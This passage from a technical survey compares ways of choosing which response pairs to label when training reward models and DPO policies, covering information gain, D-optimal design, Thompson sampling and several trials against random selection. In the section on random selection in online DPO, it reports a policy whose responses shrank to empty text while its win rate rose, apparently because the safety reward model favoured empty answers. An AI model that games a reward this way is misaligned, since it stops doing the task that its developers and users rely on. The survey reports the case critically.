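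This rule works badly when people really are divided. The Pell Grant comparison stays at 50% no matter how many people label it, so it stays at the top of the list. If the system never repeats a comparison, it moves on to other questions that split the same labellers. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) cites demonstrations in which a rule of this kind kept choosing examples that were noisy or near the boundary between two classes. The rule also misses confident mistakes, such as a prediction of 90% based only on one answer being longer.

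### Information gain

Houlsby and colleagues instead measure how much a label is expected to reduce uncertainty about the model's weights. If H is the entropy of the weights, then:

information gain = H before the label − average H after the label

The average covers both possible labels, weighted by their probabilities. Calculating it directly would take two trial refits for each comparison, or 45,000 for the 22,500 above. But a label carries exactly as much information about the weights as the weights carry about the label. The formula can therefore use the entropy of the label instead:

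information gain = h(average p) − average of h(p)

As in the earlier formula for the variance of a label, the first term is the total uncertainty and the second is the noise in the labels. Only the difference between them is uncertainty that more labels can reduce. An ensemble provides both terms without refitting. The table shows the result for an ensemble of two.

| Predictions of the two members | h(average p) | Average of h(p) | Information gain in bits | Variance of p |
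|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% and 90% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| 95% and 97% | 0.242 | 0.240 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| 40% and 50% | 0.993 | 0.985 | 0.007 | 0.0025 |
| 60% and 80% | 0.881 | 0.846 | 0.035 | 0.01 |

The original definition gives the same answer for the members at 10% and 90%. If both are equally plausible at first, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which is right. A label favoring the first response raises the probability that the 90% member is right to 90%. This leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the gain is 0.53 bits.

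The predictions in the last two rows come from *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, a set of Stanford course slides by Truong. The near-tie rule would choose the comparison with an average p of 45% over the one with 70%, even though the 70% comparison offers about five times as much information.

The learner can also have each ensemble member vote for a winner and pick the comparisons with the most evenly split votes. This is cruder, because two members that give an option a 49% and a 51% chance of winning cast opposite votes even though their predictions are almost the same.

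Another common rule picks the comparisons with the highest variance of p between members, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. When the members differ only a little, the two rules are closely related:

information gain ≈ 0.72 × variance of p / (average p × (1 − average p))

Variance and information gain usually select the same comparisons to label, but information gain gives more weight to disagreement about predictable comparisons. Two ensemble members that predict preference probabilities of 45% and 55% have the same variance as two that predict 85% and 95%, but the information gain is 0.007 bits for the first pair and 0.021 bits for the second.

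Information gain treats all information about the weights as equally valuable. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) criticises it for ignoring which predictions the model will have to make. The organ comparison might have the highest score in the pool even if almost no users ask about organs. Truong describes an alternative, which is to pick the comparison whose label should most reduce the average variance of predictions over typical inputs. This takes more computation, and the developer has to know what the typical inputs are. Houlsby and colleagues consider not needing this knowledge an advantage of information gain.

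### Optimal design

Statisticians have long studied how to choose measurements when each one is expensive. Their results carry over to reward models whose score is a weighted sum of features. Fitting such a model is a logistic regression on the difference d between the two responses' features, as Liu and colleagues point out. The information that one comparison provides about the weights is:

information = p(1 − p) × d dᵀ

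This is the same term that each training comparison added to the matrix H in the Bayesian linear head. The factor p(1 − p) is largest for an even match, and d dᵀ grows as the responses become more different. One can increase while the other decreases. Suppose responses differ only in accuracy, and each unit of accuracy adds 1 to the reward gap.

| Difference in accuracy | p | p(1 − p) | Information |
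|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.007 | 0.17 |

Comparing two equally accurate answers teaches the model nothing about how much accuracy matters, even though the answers are closely matched. When accuracy is the only feature, the most informative comparison has a p of 92%. With several features, two responses can be very different and still closely matched, for example when one is much more concise and the other much more accurate. Those comparisons are even more informative.

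To combine many comparisons, Shen and colleagues recommend D-optimal design, which makes the determinant of H as large as possible. This minimises the volume of the region that contains the plausible weights. Adding one comparison multiplies the determinant by 1 + p(1 − p) × dᵀH⁻¹d, and dᵀH⁻¹d is the variance of the reward gap. The score of a single comparison is therefore:

score = p(1 − p) × variance of the reward gap

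In the earlier example with 100 labels on conciseness, H was about 26 for conciseness and 1 for accuracy. If p is 50%, a new comparison that differs by one unit of conciseness scores 0.25/26, or about 0.01, while one that differs by one unit of accuracy scores 0.25. The accuracy comparison scores only 0.02 if p is 98%.

This formula also shows how the rules are related. When the uncertainty is small, they rank comparisons approximately as follows:

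| Rule | Ranks comparisons by |
|---|---|
| Near-tie | p(1 − p) |
| Most uncertain gap | variance of the gap |
| Information gain and D-optimal design | p(1 − p) × variance of the gap |
| Highest variance of p | (p(1 − p))² × variance of the gap |

Shen and colleagues tested eight rules on Anthropic's public datasets of helpful and harmless answers. They used embeddings from three language models with 2 to 8 billion weights, trained a small network on top, and applied the D-optimal formula to its last layer. Another reward model simulated the labeller. They measured how well the trained model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and how good its top choice was. D-optimal design did best and gave the most stable results over five runs, whether or not the determinant included earlier labels. Several other rules, including near-tie and information gain, varied far more between runs.

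This is good evidence for D-optimal design in that setting, but it relies on features that already capture what people care about. A simulated labeller also uses a single scale of quality, so the test did not include the disagreements between groups of people that make real near-ties wasteful to label.

DPO has no separate reward model with a convenient last layer. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, therefore use the gradient of each response's implied reward with respect to the policy's weights. Let g be the difference between the two responses' gradients, and V the sum of g gᵀ over the comparisons already chosen. ActiveDPO picks the comparison with the highest value of:

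score = gᵀ V⁻¹ g

This estimates how uncertain the gap is and leaves out p(1 − p). To keep the computation manageable, Lin and colleagues calculate gradients only for a low-rank adapter and compress each one to 8,192 numbers by random projection. They also scale all gradients to the same magnitude, because otherwise a response's length would affect its chance of being chosen.

In each round of Lin and colleagues' experiments, the policy wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and ActiveDPO chose 50 of the 3,000 possible comparisons. Across three policies and two datasets, ActiveDPO generally produced responses with higher rewards than random choice and two other rules, although all the methods ended with similar rewards in one of the six settings. The experiment's main weakness is that the same kind of reward model supplied the labels and graded the final responses. Another limitation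 is that the theory behind the rule applies to very wide, fully connected networks, and Lin and colleagues only argue that it extends to language models.

They also found that the best training data depends on the policy. They fine-tuned two copies of one model on different data, then trained both on each of three sets of comparisons. One set gave the highest win rate for one copy and the lowest for the other. A dataset that active learning built for one policy may therefore be a poor choice for another.

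### A guarantee for near-ties

D-optimal design chooses comparisons that help estimate all the weights well. Much of that precision is unnecessary if the developer only needs to know which response wins. If the estimated gap between two responses' scores is 3 ± 2, the first response is clearly better even though the size of the gap is very uncertain. An estimate of 0.1 ± 0.3 is more precise, but either response could be better.

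Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, turn this observation into a simple rule:

score = margin of error of the gap − size of the estimated gap

The gap of 3 ± 2 scores −1, and the gap of 0.1 ± 0.3 scores 0.2. A comparison with a negative score is settled, so the learner skips it. Unlike the plain near-tie rule, this rule also requires the gap to be uncertain.

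Zhao and Jun prove a guarantee for a more elaborate method based on the same idea. The method receives a fixed pool of comparisons and has to predict the favourite in every one, with high probability. The main term in the number of labels it needs is proportional to:

ρ* = smallest achievable value of the largest (variance of gap / gap²) in the pool

"Smallest achievable" means under the best division of the labels among the comparisons. Halving a gap can quadruple the number of labels required. The researchers also derive a minimum number of labels for any method with the same reliability. If no gap in the pool exceeds 2.2, ρ* is at most 1.4 times the corresponding quantity in that minimum. For gaps of up to 5, it can be 19 times as large. The full guarantee also includes constants, logarithmic factors and other terms.

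For example, suppose a pool contains 100 unrelated comparisons, 99 with a gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1. A rule that always picks the comparison whose gap is most uncertain spreads its labels almost evenly. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it needs on the order of 100/0.1², or 10,000, labels, while the simple rule needs 100 + 1/0.1², or 200, because it stops labelling the 99 easy comparisons early.

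The guarantee rests on strong assumptions. The reward must be a weighted sum of known features, all labels must follow one preference model, and no comparison can be an exact tie. Users of the method must also know in advance how flat the preference curve can get. After the adaptive rounds, they must collect a new label for every comparison the method chose, because the statistical bound doesn't hold for data chosen using earlier labels.

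The assumption about ties matters most in practice. With a gap of exactly 0, ρ* is infinite and the method might never stop. The simple rule has a milder problem, which is that a real tie always keeps a positive score, so all the remaining labels go to ties once the other comparisons are settled. Those labels have little value, since it hardly matters which response 50.1% of people prefer. A developer could avoid this by treating a comparison as settled once its whole interval lies between, say, 45% and 55%.

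Zhao and Jun tested the simple rule on Anthropic's human labels, using fixed embeddings from a 2-billion-parameter model and choosing 50 comparisons per round. Averaged over 50 runs, reward models trained with this rule predicted held-out labels more accurately than those trained with five other rules. D-optimal design did well early on but improved slowly after that, while the near-tie rule started slowly and caught up. Zhao and Jun also used the trained reward models to pick the best of eight responses. Two larger reward models rated the picks made with the simple rule higher, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

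A test of the more elaborate method used artificial data with 60 easy comparisons and 40 hard ones. The near-tie rule did far worse than the others because it chose the hard comparisons to label. These all depended on similar features, so their labels gave little information about the features that decided the easy ones.

### Finding the best response

A developer who wants a better policy has less reason to care about the ranking of bad responses. Suppose two equally plausible versions of a reward model score four responses as follows:

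| Response | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | −1 | −4 |
| D | −4 | −1 |

The information gain is 0.72 bits for comparing C with D and 0.16 bits for comparing A with B, because the versions' predictions differ more for C and D. Choosing by information gain therefore selects C and D, which are both bad responses. The near-tie rule doesn't favor either comparison, since the average p is 50% for both.

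Thompson sampling looks for the best response instead. It picks one version at random and takes the response that version ranks highest, then repeats this to find an opponent. If both draws give the same response, it repeats the second draw. In the example, it always compares A with B. As labels accumulate, most of the plausible versions rank the same response highest, and weaker responses rarely appear in comparisons.

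Thompson sampling is one of several solutions to the dueling bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins. Lin and colleagues trace the problem to 2009 work by Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims. The usual measure of success is regret, or how much worse the chosen options were than the best one. Regret suits a live product, where users have to read the responses they compare.

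Optimistic rules also look for the best response. They judge each response by the highest quality that the data still allow. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, build this into the training of the policy. They add a margin of error to the estimated reward gap and give the policy a bonus based on the resulting probability:

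optimistic p = sigmoid(estimated gap + margin of error)

The margin is larger for kinds of comparison that are rare in the data. If the estimated gap is −0.5 and the margin is 1.5, the optimistic p is 73%, compared with an ordinary p of 38%. If the estimated gap is −3 and the margin is the same, the optimistic p is 18%. The policy therefore keeps producing unfamiliar responses that might be good, but not ones that are almost certainly bad. Without the margin, a few unlucky labels can make the policy stop producing a promising style before labellers have seen enough of it. The theoretical guarantee again holds only if the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

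These rules provide little information about poor responses, which is a drawback if the reward model must later recognise them, for example as a filter. One compromise is to weigh uncertainty against strength when choosing opponents, as Cercola and colleagues did with a setting in their method.

### Large gaps

Other rules choose the comparisons with the largest estimated gaps. In the example, these comparisons pair A or B with C or D, with an average gap of 5. If the reward model is right, the label is almost certain in advance and provides only about 0.005 to 0.02 bits of information, depending on the pair.

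Comparisons with a large estimated gap can still be worth labelling. Hard labels are more reliable when the true gap is large: 10% of labels go to the less popular response at a gap of 2.2, compared with 45% at a gap of 0.2. A dataset of large gaps therefore gives DPO clear examples of good and bad responses. A large estimated gap can also be wrong, in which case the label corrects a confident mistake. Information gain is calculated as if the ensemble's probabilities were correct, so it will miss a mistake that all the members share.

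A 2024 method by William Muldrew and colleagues uses the estimated gap as part of its score. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the method did well with one policy but worse than random choice with another. They suggest that large gaps help early on, when many of the model's confident predictions are wrong, but help less later, when most are right and training on them changes little.

For a given reward model, the near-tie rule and the large-gap rule rank comparisons in opposite orders. Both can be reasonable because they serve different purposes.

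| Aim | Comparisons to label | Suitable rules |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate reward model | Those on which plausible models disagree | Information gain, D-optimal design |
| Correct winner for every pair in a pool | Those whose winner is still uncertain | Zhao and Jun's rule |
| Good policy | Those between candidates for the best response | Thompson sampling, optimistic rules |
| Clear training examples for DPO | Those with an obvious difference in quality | Large gap |

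A dataset collected for one aim can be a poor fit for another. A dataset in which one answer is always much better than the other does not show which comparisons divide people, while a dataset of only near-ties contains few clear examples of a good answer.

### Choosing a batch

Labellers usually work in parallel, so the learner has to choose many comparisons before it receives any of their labels. *BatchBALD* (2019) explains that Houlsby and colleagues' rule was meant for choosing one item at a time and retraining after each one. Retraining a large network takes too long for this, so developers often just take the highest-scoring items at once.

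Similar comparisons get similar scores, which is a problem because their labels provide overlapping information. Suppose two ensemble members predict 10% and 90% for a question about organs, and the pool contains five near-copies of it. Each copy has an information gain of 0.53 bits, so their scores add up to 2.65. But finding out which member is right takes only 1 bit, and all five labels together provide about 0.96, so the last few labels would be better used on something else.

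BatchBALD solves this by calculating the information gain of the whole batch together. ActiveDPO uses less computation. It adds each chosen comparison to V before choosing the next, which lowers the scores of similar comparisons without needing any labels. Asghari and colleagues' system takes one comparison from each of 64 prompts, which at least prevents a batch from concentrating on a single prompt.

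Maximising the determinant in D-optimal design also favours variety, because repeated information in one direction increases it less and less. Finding the best batch exactly is impractical, so Shen and colleagues score every comparison by how much the determinant of the whole pool depends on it. Two identical comparisons get identical scores, so this shortcut can still select both. Their method worked better with smaller batches, which require more frequent retraining, but retraining their small network on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes.

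### Choosing prompts and labellers

A developer can also save labels by choosing better prompts. If every response to a prompt is about equally good, no comparison between them will teach the policy much. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, generate five responses to each prompt and use a single reward model to calculate:

preference variance = average of (p − 0.5)² over all pairs of responses

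Preference variance measures how much the responses differ in quality, not how much ensemble members disagree. It also differs from the largest reward gap. Suppose a prompt has four responses, two good and two bad, with a reward gap of 5 between the groups. Four of the six pairs then have a clear winner, and the preference variance is 0.16. If only one response is good and the other three are equally bad, the largest gap is still 5, but only three pairs have a clear winner and the variance falls to 0.12.

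Guo and colleagues trained policies with DPO on the half of the prompts with the highest preference variance. In tests with two datasets and three sizes of reward model, these policies had win rates 1 to 2 percentage points higher than policies trained on the half with the largest reward gaps. On UltraFeedback, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave a final win rate of 37.0%, while training on all the prompts peaked at 36.5%. These differences are small, and an AI judge decided the winners.

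The theoretical argument for the method is also weaker than it looks. It relies on the claim that DPO's gradient for a prompt must be small if the policy's own preference variance is small. But before training, the policy matches its starting model, so its implied p is 50% for every pair and its preference variance is 0 for every prompt. DPO's gradient is generally not 0 at that point, since otherwise training could never begin.

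Shen and colleagues also tried comparing responses to different prompts, which helped every selection rule, especially the near-tie rule. This may work less well with people, who would have to decide, for example, whether a good recipe is better than a good poem, whereas a simulated labeller can always compare two responses by their scores.

The learner can also choose labellers. Zhao and Jun mention a 2024 method by Pangpang Liu, Chengchun Shi and Will Wei Sun that extends D-optimal design to labellers with different levels of expertise. In a simple model of why this could help, each labeller has a reliability factor a, so that p = sigmoid(a × gap), and the information in a label is a² × p(1 − p) × d dᵀ. This makes experts most useful on close comparisons. On an even match, a labeller with a factor of 2 provides four times as much information as one with a factor of 1. At a gap of 3, however,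 the more reliable labeller picks the favourite 99.8% of the time, and the less reliable one's label provides more than four times as much information about the size of the gap.

This reasoning assumes that labellers differ only in how reliably they judge a shared scale of quality. If they have different tastes, a rule that favours "reliable" labellers will send fewer comparisons to people with unusual preferences, and the reward model will learn less about what those people want.

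## Trials of active selection against random selection

A selection rule is useful only if the model learns more from labels on the selected comparisons than from the same number of labels on randomly chosen ones. Random selection is a strong baseline because it requires no extra work and covers a wide range of comparisons. Trials comparing the two have produced conflicting results. In one, a policy needed less than a tenth of the usual number of labels, while in others active selection made no difference or made results worse.

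### Existing human labels on summaries

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used 92,858 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts that people had labelled for an earlier project. They hid the labels and let the learner reveal 4,096 of them. For each label, the learner drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one that its rule ranked highest. Gleave and Irving tested the near-tie rule, the highest variance of p within an ensemble, and a version of Thompson sampling, running each five times with reward models of 417 million weights. None of the rules produced significantly more accurate reward models than random selection, whether the test summaries covered Reddit posts or news articles.

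Checking the ensemble's uncertainty estimates directly requires the true preference probabilities, so the researchers trained a reward model on all the human labels, treated its predictions as the truth and used it to label comparisons for new ensembles. If disagreement is a good measure of uncertainty, the members should disagree most where their average prediction is most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was only 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Even with 42 members, disagreement explains only about 13% of the variation in error.

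The members' shared pretraining may explain the weak correlation but not the failure of the near-tie rule, which doesn't use disagreement among members. Gleave and Irving suggest that people disagreed much more about some summaries than others, and that the rule therefore mostly selected comparisons that people disagreed about.

The experiment also left little room for improvement. A reward model of this size matched the labellers' choices only 62% of the time even when trained on the full training set, which had more than 20 times as many labels. A selection rule that doubled the value of each label might therefore have raised accuracy too little to detect in five runs. The learner could also choose only from existing pairs of summaries, and Gleave and Irving note that new pairs might have been more informative.

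### A tenfold saving in labels

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind report the largest gain. They trained a Gemma policy with 9 billion weights on up to 200,000 prompts about writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. A reward model, based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, simulated the labeller. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy matched the win rate that standard training reached with 200,000. The win rate is the average probability, according to the reward model, that the policy's response to a new prompt beats the starting policy's.

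However, the two methods differ in more than how they choose comparisons. The researchers tested four methods:

| Method | Source of the responses | Comparison labelled for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | A random pair |
| Periodic | A policy retrained after every 25,600 labels | A random pair |
| Online | A policy updated after every 64 labels | A random pair from 16 responses |
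| Information-directed | A policy updated after every 64 labels | The pair from 16 responses with the highest variance of p |

The tenfold saving is relative to the offline method, so it includes the benefit of labelling fresh responses from an improving policy. Comparing the information-directed method with the online one shows the effect of choosing pairs. The only other difference between these two is that the information-directed method's reward model has a larger output network, and a larger network didn't help the other methods.

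Online updating with random pairs did much better than offline training, and actively selecting the pairs improved results further. The paper plots a curve for each method but gives a number only for the total saving, which was tenfold. The results are good evidence that both online updating and active selection help, but they don't show how much of the saving came from active selection.

Online updating also depended on adding a small positive constant to every training signal. The signal for a response is otherwise p − 0.5, where p is the probability that it beats the other response in its pair. The constant prevented a problem seen in earlier online methods, which improved for a while and then got much worse. Some of the total saving therefore comes from a training technique unrelated to uncertainty.

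The paper also projects a thousandfold saving at a million labels. This is an extrapolation from curves of the form:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are fitted constants, so the saving grows as a power of the number of labels. The measured saving is tenfold at 20,000 labels. To reach 1,000-fold at a million, it would have to grow with a power of about 1.2. With a power of 0.5, it would reach only about 70-fold. The projected thousandfold saving therefore depends heavily on the shape of the curve. It also requires predicting how offline training would perform with a billion labels, 5,000 times the number of training prompts.

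### Nine rules on the same prompts

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of choosing pairs of responses. Thirty open-weight language models, with between 0.5 and 671 billion weights, each wrote a response to each of about 60,000 prompts. An ensemble of 20 small heads estimated the rewards and their uncertainty. An AI judge, Qwen3-235B, scored responses from 1 to 5, and the higher-scored response in each pair counted as preferred.

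The researchers then used each dataset to train an 8-billion-weight policy with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. They tested the policy on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat, and the reward model on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. The table gives improvements over the untrained model in points out of 100. The researchers treat differences below 0.8 points for the policy and 2 points for the reward model as noise.

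| How the pair is chosen | Average score gap (1–5 scale) | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.96 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Best of four and a random other | 0.94 | +3.6 | +28.7 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 3.32 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| Qwen3-32B against Qwen3-0.6B | 1.63 | +13.7 | +10.0 |
| InfoMax (most uncertain p) | 0.51 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.27 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
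| MaxMinLCB (safest response and its toughest rival) | 0.18 | +1.6 | +23.0 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) | 2.78 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB (largest optimistic gap) | 2.59 | +12.0 | +33.9 |

InfoMax, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB come from research on dueling bandits, and all three produced worse policies than random choice. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found excellent responses but usually compared two of them, which gave DPO little contrast to learn from. InfoMax often chose responses from small models whose quality was hard to predict. It also bounded each reward separately, which can overstate the uncertainty of a comparison.

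DRTS and DeltaUCB are new rules for selecting pairs of responses with a large gap in quality. DRTS draws plausible scores for all the responses and takes the highest-scoring one, then draws new scores and takes the lowest-scoring one. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest optimistic estimate of p, the probability that one response is preferred to the other. With either rule, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced better policies than 60,000 randomly selected ones.

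The best policy came from a rule that uses no labels or uncertainty estimates. It always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and assumes that the larger model's response is better. Much of DPO's gain therefore came from the contrast between the paired responses, not from information in the labels. None of the nine rules chose pairs with the largest estimated gap while ignoring uncertainty, so the trial can't show whether the uncertainty estimates contributed anything. But the no-label rule produced by far the worst reward model, probably because all its comparisons came from the same two models.

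The large-gap rules' lead over random choice in training policies is well established for DPO. Over five repeats, DRTS averaged +11.4 and DeltaUCB +10.1, more than twice the +4.6 for random choice. Their lead in reward modelling is less certain, because in the same repeats they averaged +27.7 and +28.2, about the same as the single random run. The comparison also favours the active rules because their settings were chosen from up to 12 combinations by results on the same benchmark. Still, the two rules beat random choice in seven of eight reward-model comparisons across four collections of prompts, so they probably have a small advantage.

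DRTS's lead over random selection also depended on the training method. It was 8.1 points with DPO, 3.5 with IPO and 1.5 with SimPO, a method related to DPO that adjusts for response length. The lead with SimPO is no larger than the typical variation between runs.

### Random selection in online DPO

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested active selection with policies that kept generating new responses as they learned. The researchers trained four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion weights on harmless answers, helpful answers and general instructions. The labels came from three reward models of different quality and three versions of GPT-5. The judge that supplied the labels also compared the trained policy with its starting point. The researchers also measured the policies' accuracy on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning to see whether they had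 lost other abilities.

The active rule was based on Muldrew and colleagues' method. It first picked the prompts where the policy's responses were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest implied reward gap. Random selection used the same number of labels. The table shows four of the 27 combinations of task, judge and policy, averaged over three runs.

| Task, judge and policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Change in accuracy, random | Change in accuracy, active |
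|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Harmless answers, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Helpful answers, Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 62.3% | 64.3% | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Harmless answers, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |

Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations. It led in all six that used a GPT-5 judge, by 3 to 19 points. In these six, accuracy changed little with either method, so the higher win rates did not come from policies that had lost their other abilities.

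In some runs, the policy stopped giving sensible answers. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with Beaver, a reward model designed for safety, the average length of Gemma-2B's responses fell from 206 characters to zero. Its win rate still rose above 70%, apparently because Beaver scored empty responses higher than risky ones.

Active selection seemed to prevent such collapses when Gemma-2B learned harmless answers. With random selection, the model's accuracy fell by 9.6 points under one judge and 12.4 under another, while with active selection it hardly changed. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may stabilise fragile training, but the evidence is thin. In another setting, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random selection. Average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six settings with random selection and three with active selection.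 If one of three runs collapsed by 28 points, the average would fall by that much, so these counts may reflect only a few bad runs.

The trial tested only one active selection rule. It is strong evidence against using that rule by default with policies of this size, but weaker evidence against active selection in general.

### Why the results disagree

The share of comparisons worth labelling limits how much any selection rule can gain over random choice. Suppose a perfect rule picks one comparison from 16 drawn at random. If 10% of all comparisons are useful, at least one of the 16 will be useful 81% of the time (1 − 0.9^16), so the rule finds useful comparisons about eight times as often as random choice does. If 80% are useful, the rule can do at most 1.25 times as well as random choice.

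Oh and colleagues think their trial was like the second case, because fresh responses from the policy being trained are nearly all relevant to what it has to learn. Melikidze and colleagues tested the effect of the pool. With DRTS, the policy gained 11.2 points when the pool came from all 30 models, 9.0 when it came from the five largest and five smallest, and only 1.7 when it came from the 15 largest, which seldom wrote bad responses. A large-gap rule therefore needs a pool with large differences in quality. Other rules may not, since Asghari and colleagues drew all 16 responses from a single policy and still gained from choosing among them.

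The label budget may also matter. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports significant gains from adaptive rules when labels are scarce, and argues that random pairs are often redundant then. But a small budget doesn't guarantee a gain, since Gleave and Irving found none with 1,024 labels either.

Selecting comparisons by ensemble disagreement can't work well if disagreement is unrelated to error. The weak correlation between the two in Gleave and Irving's trial is a plausible reason for its result. Asghari and colleagues used 100 fixed random networks to keep the ensemble's predictions from converging, and Melikidze and colleagues built their ensemble on a reward model already trained on millions of comparisons.

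Better estimates don't always make selection more useful. In the robotics trial by Zhou and Biyik, PreferenceEKF predicted labels as well as or better than the other methods, but gained almost nothing from active selection. If a model learns quickly from random comparisons, selection has less left to improve. The results also depended on the selection rule. With information gain, all five uncertainty methods did at least as well as with random choice. With the near-tie rule or the variance of p, at least one method did worse than with random choice.

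With DPO, the labelled pairs have to be good training examples as well as informative. Asghari and colleagues handled these two requirements separately. They chose pairs for labelling by the variance of p and used the labels to improve a reward model. The reward model then scored all 16 responses, and the policy learned from the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as well as from the labelled pair. This gave the policy examples with large gaps in score without requiring extra labels. This may be why a rule based on disagreement worked for them but InfoMax produced poor policies in the trial by Melikidze and colleagues.

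Oh and colleagues also chose pairs with large gaps but saw no consistent gain. One likely reason is that they calculated the gaps from the policy's own implied rewards, which are all 0 before training, so at first there was no basis for choosing one pair over another. Another is that all the responses came from one model, so fewer pairs differed greatly in quality than in a pool of responses from 30 models.

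The two trials used different baselines. The tenfold saving in the Google DeepMind trial is relative to training on responses from a policy that never changes. The random baseline in the online DPO trial already used fresh responses from the current policy. The Google DeepMind trial's closest comparison to that one is between its online and information-directed methods, but the size of the difference between them is not stated. Comparing the two headline results therefore overstates how much the trials conflict.

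Pairing a large model with a small one produced the best policy and the worst reward model in the same trial, so studies that measured only one or the other would have reached opposite conclusions. General chat, where an AI judge compares responses, contributed most to the policy's gains in the nine-rule trial. Without it, the average gain falls from 12.7 to 8.3 points for DRTS, the large-gap rule, and from 4.6 to 3.6 for random choice, so DRTS still wins, but by less. Asghari and colleagues report only win rates, which can rise while a policy becomes useless, as the empty answers from Gemma-2B show.

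### Human and simulated labellers

Only the oldest of the four trials used human labels to compare active with random selection. Asghari and colleagues argue that their simulated labeller is a demanding substitute because it is much larger than the policy, so its preferences are hard for the policy to represent. They also added noise by drawing each label at random according to p. But the labeller scored every response on one scale, so the trial leaves out firm disagreements like the Pell Grant one, which are one of the main reasons selection fails with people.

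The AI judge in the nine-rule trial had no random noise, since the response with the higher score always won. It agreed with human judgements only 62.7% of the time on a standard set of chatbot comparisons. Human labels would probably do the most harm to the rules that choose near-equal responses, because people are least consistent when choosing between such responses. The large-gap rules might therefore keep their lead with human labellers, but the trial didn't test this.

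Results with human labels from other studies are also mixed. Zhao and Jun's rule did well on such labels, but active selection helped none of the methods that Zhou and Biyik tested on them. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) tried four selection rules on a different task, recognising hate speech on TikTok, with both human and AI labels. None reliably beat random selection. Picking the items with the highest entropy did best in 11 of 12 combinations, but its lead was small.

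A trial with human labels can still miss the effect of active selection on the labellers. Gleave and Irving used labels that people had already given to comparisons nobody had chosen for their difficulty. A labeller who sees one difficult comparison after another may take longer over each or make more mistakes. A fair trial would have people label comparisons as each method selects them, and would count their hours as well as their labels.

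### Computing cost against label cost

Suppose that one actively chosen label is worth g random ones, a label costs c and choosing a comparison costs an extra s. The same result then takes N random labels at a cost of c each, or N/g chosen labels at a cost of c + s each. Active selection is cheaper if:

s < (g − 1) × c

In the trial by Oh and colleagues, one cycle of choosing comparisons and updating the policy took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection. With a batch size of 64, the difference is about 2.7 seconds per label. Gleave and Irving assume that a person takes five minutes per comparison. At that rate, if an hour of computing costs as much as an hour of labelling, active selection saves money when g is above 1.01. With an AI judge that takes one second per comparison, g must be above 3.7. The extra computing therefore adds very little to the cost of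 human labels but a lot to the cost of AI labels. In either case, the money is wasted if g is 1 or less, as it was in most of their settings.

Choosing pairs took much less computation in the Google DeepMind trial. Both online methods generated 16 responses per prompt, so active selection added only the small networks that estimate uncertainty.

The nine-rule trial had different computing needs, because a large-gap rule needs all 30 responses to a prompt before it can choose two. Melikidze and colleagues estimate 600 GPU hours for generating all the responses, another 600 for judging them and 32 for running the selection. The table uses these figures to set 60,000 random comparisons against 10,000 chosen ones, which produced a better policy. It assumes that the 30 models cost the same to run and that people need five minutes per comparison.

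| Cost | 60,000 random comparisons | 10,000 chosen comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Generating responses | 40 GPU hours | 100 GPU hours |
| Selecting pairs | None | 5 GPU hours |
| Labelling by an AI judge | 40 GPU hours | 7 GPU hours |
| Labelling by people instead | 5,000 hours of work | 833 hours of work |

With an AI judge, collecting comparisons by active selection takes 112 GPU hours, against 80 for random selection, even though active selection uses a sixth as many labels. With human labellers, active selection saves over 4,000 hours of work and uses an extra 65 GPU hours. This estimate assumes that the gain carries over to human labels, and it leaves out the millions of comparisons used to train the reward model that guided the selection.

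Developers can also save money by replacing human labellers with an AI. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* found that active selection made human labelling cheaper, but not as cheap as having an AI label many items. A developer who trusts an AI judge therefore has little reason to economise on labels. Active selection is most valuable where only people can give the right answer and their time is expensive, but it has been tested least in those cases.

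## Held-out tests and cross-validation

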